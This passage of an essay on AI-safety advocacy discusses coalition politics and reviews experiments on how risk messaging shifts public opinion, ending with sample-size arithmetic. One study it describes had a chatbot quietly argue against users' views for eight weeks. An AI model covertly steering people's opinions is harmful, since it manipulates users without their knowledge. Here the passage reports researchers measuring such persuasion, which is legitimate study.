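An alliance of people worried about AI would have difficulty agreeing on what to ask for. A resident of Edgewater may be satisfied if the data centre goes to another town. An illustrator may want payment for the pictures used to train an image generator, while a safety campaigner wants limits on the next generation of models. AI companies could divide the alliance by giving one group what it wants. The United Nations talks on human cloning broke down over a similar disagreement.

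Adding some groups to an alliance can drive others away. Environmental organisations bring members and money, but the environment is one of the issues on which Republicans and Democrats differ most. An alliance built around human control and protection for workers would have a better chance of keeping support from both parties. Its members could disagree about everything else if they all supported one specific measure, such as requiring AI systems to pass independent tests before release.

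### What experiments have found

Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, one of the main disputes between these strategies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

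Warnings of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The warnings did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence that they did came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone could easily have produced a few striking results. After they corrected for this, the drop in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance.

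Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is good advice for campaigners, who can mention both kinds of risk with little fear that one message will cancel the other. But the experiments tested readers, so they don't settle whether extinction warnings distract governments, whose regulators would have to investigate both with the same staff.

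A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), suggests that a longer argument can change people's estimates of the risk. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

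Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range among the seven that people could choose from. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. The effect was largest among those who knew least about the subject. The table omits one person who had never heard of it.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
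|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern suggests that campaigners gain most from reaching new people and little from warning the same audience again. The group of experts is too small to support any conclusion, since only two changed their answers. The whole audience was also unusual, as 93% agreed even before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected.

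Random assignment would have dealt with some of this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design in which people answer questions, read one of several sets of articles and answer again. One set emphasises severe, large-scale risks from AI. Comparing the groups' answers shows how much of any change comes from the articles rather than from answering the same questions twice.

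The most serious doubt is whether any of these effects would hold outside a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with 3,160 people and an economic policy unrelated to AI safety. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of the policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

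An argument can evidently be powerful when someone considers it carefully, but people rarely do that in ordinary life. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were paying attention to headlines they might otherwise have scrolled past, and the Harvard audience had set aside an evening. A national campaign would reach far more people but hold their attention for much less time, so its effect on each person would probably be closer to 1 point than to 21.

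Effects that small are hard to detect. An experiment needs roughly n = 3.92 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d on a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split. A 21-point effect (d = 0.21) requires about 90 people per group, while a 1-point effect requires about 39,000. Campaigners who test their messages on a few hundred people will therefore detect only large, immediate effects. To find out which effects last, they would need to survey a much larger sample, then survey the same people again months later, asking whether AI had become more important to their votes as well as whether it worried them.
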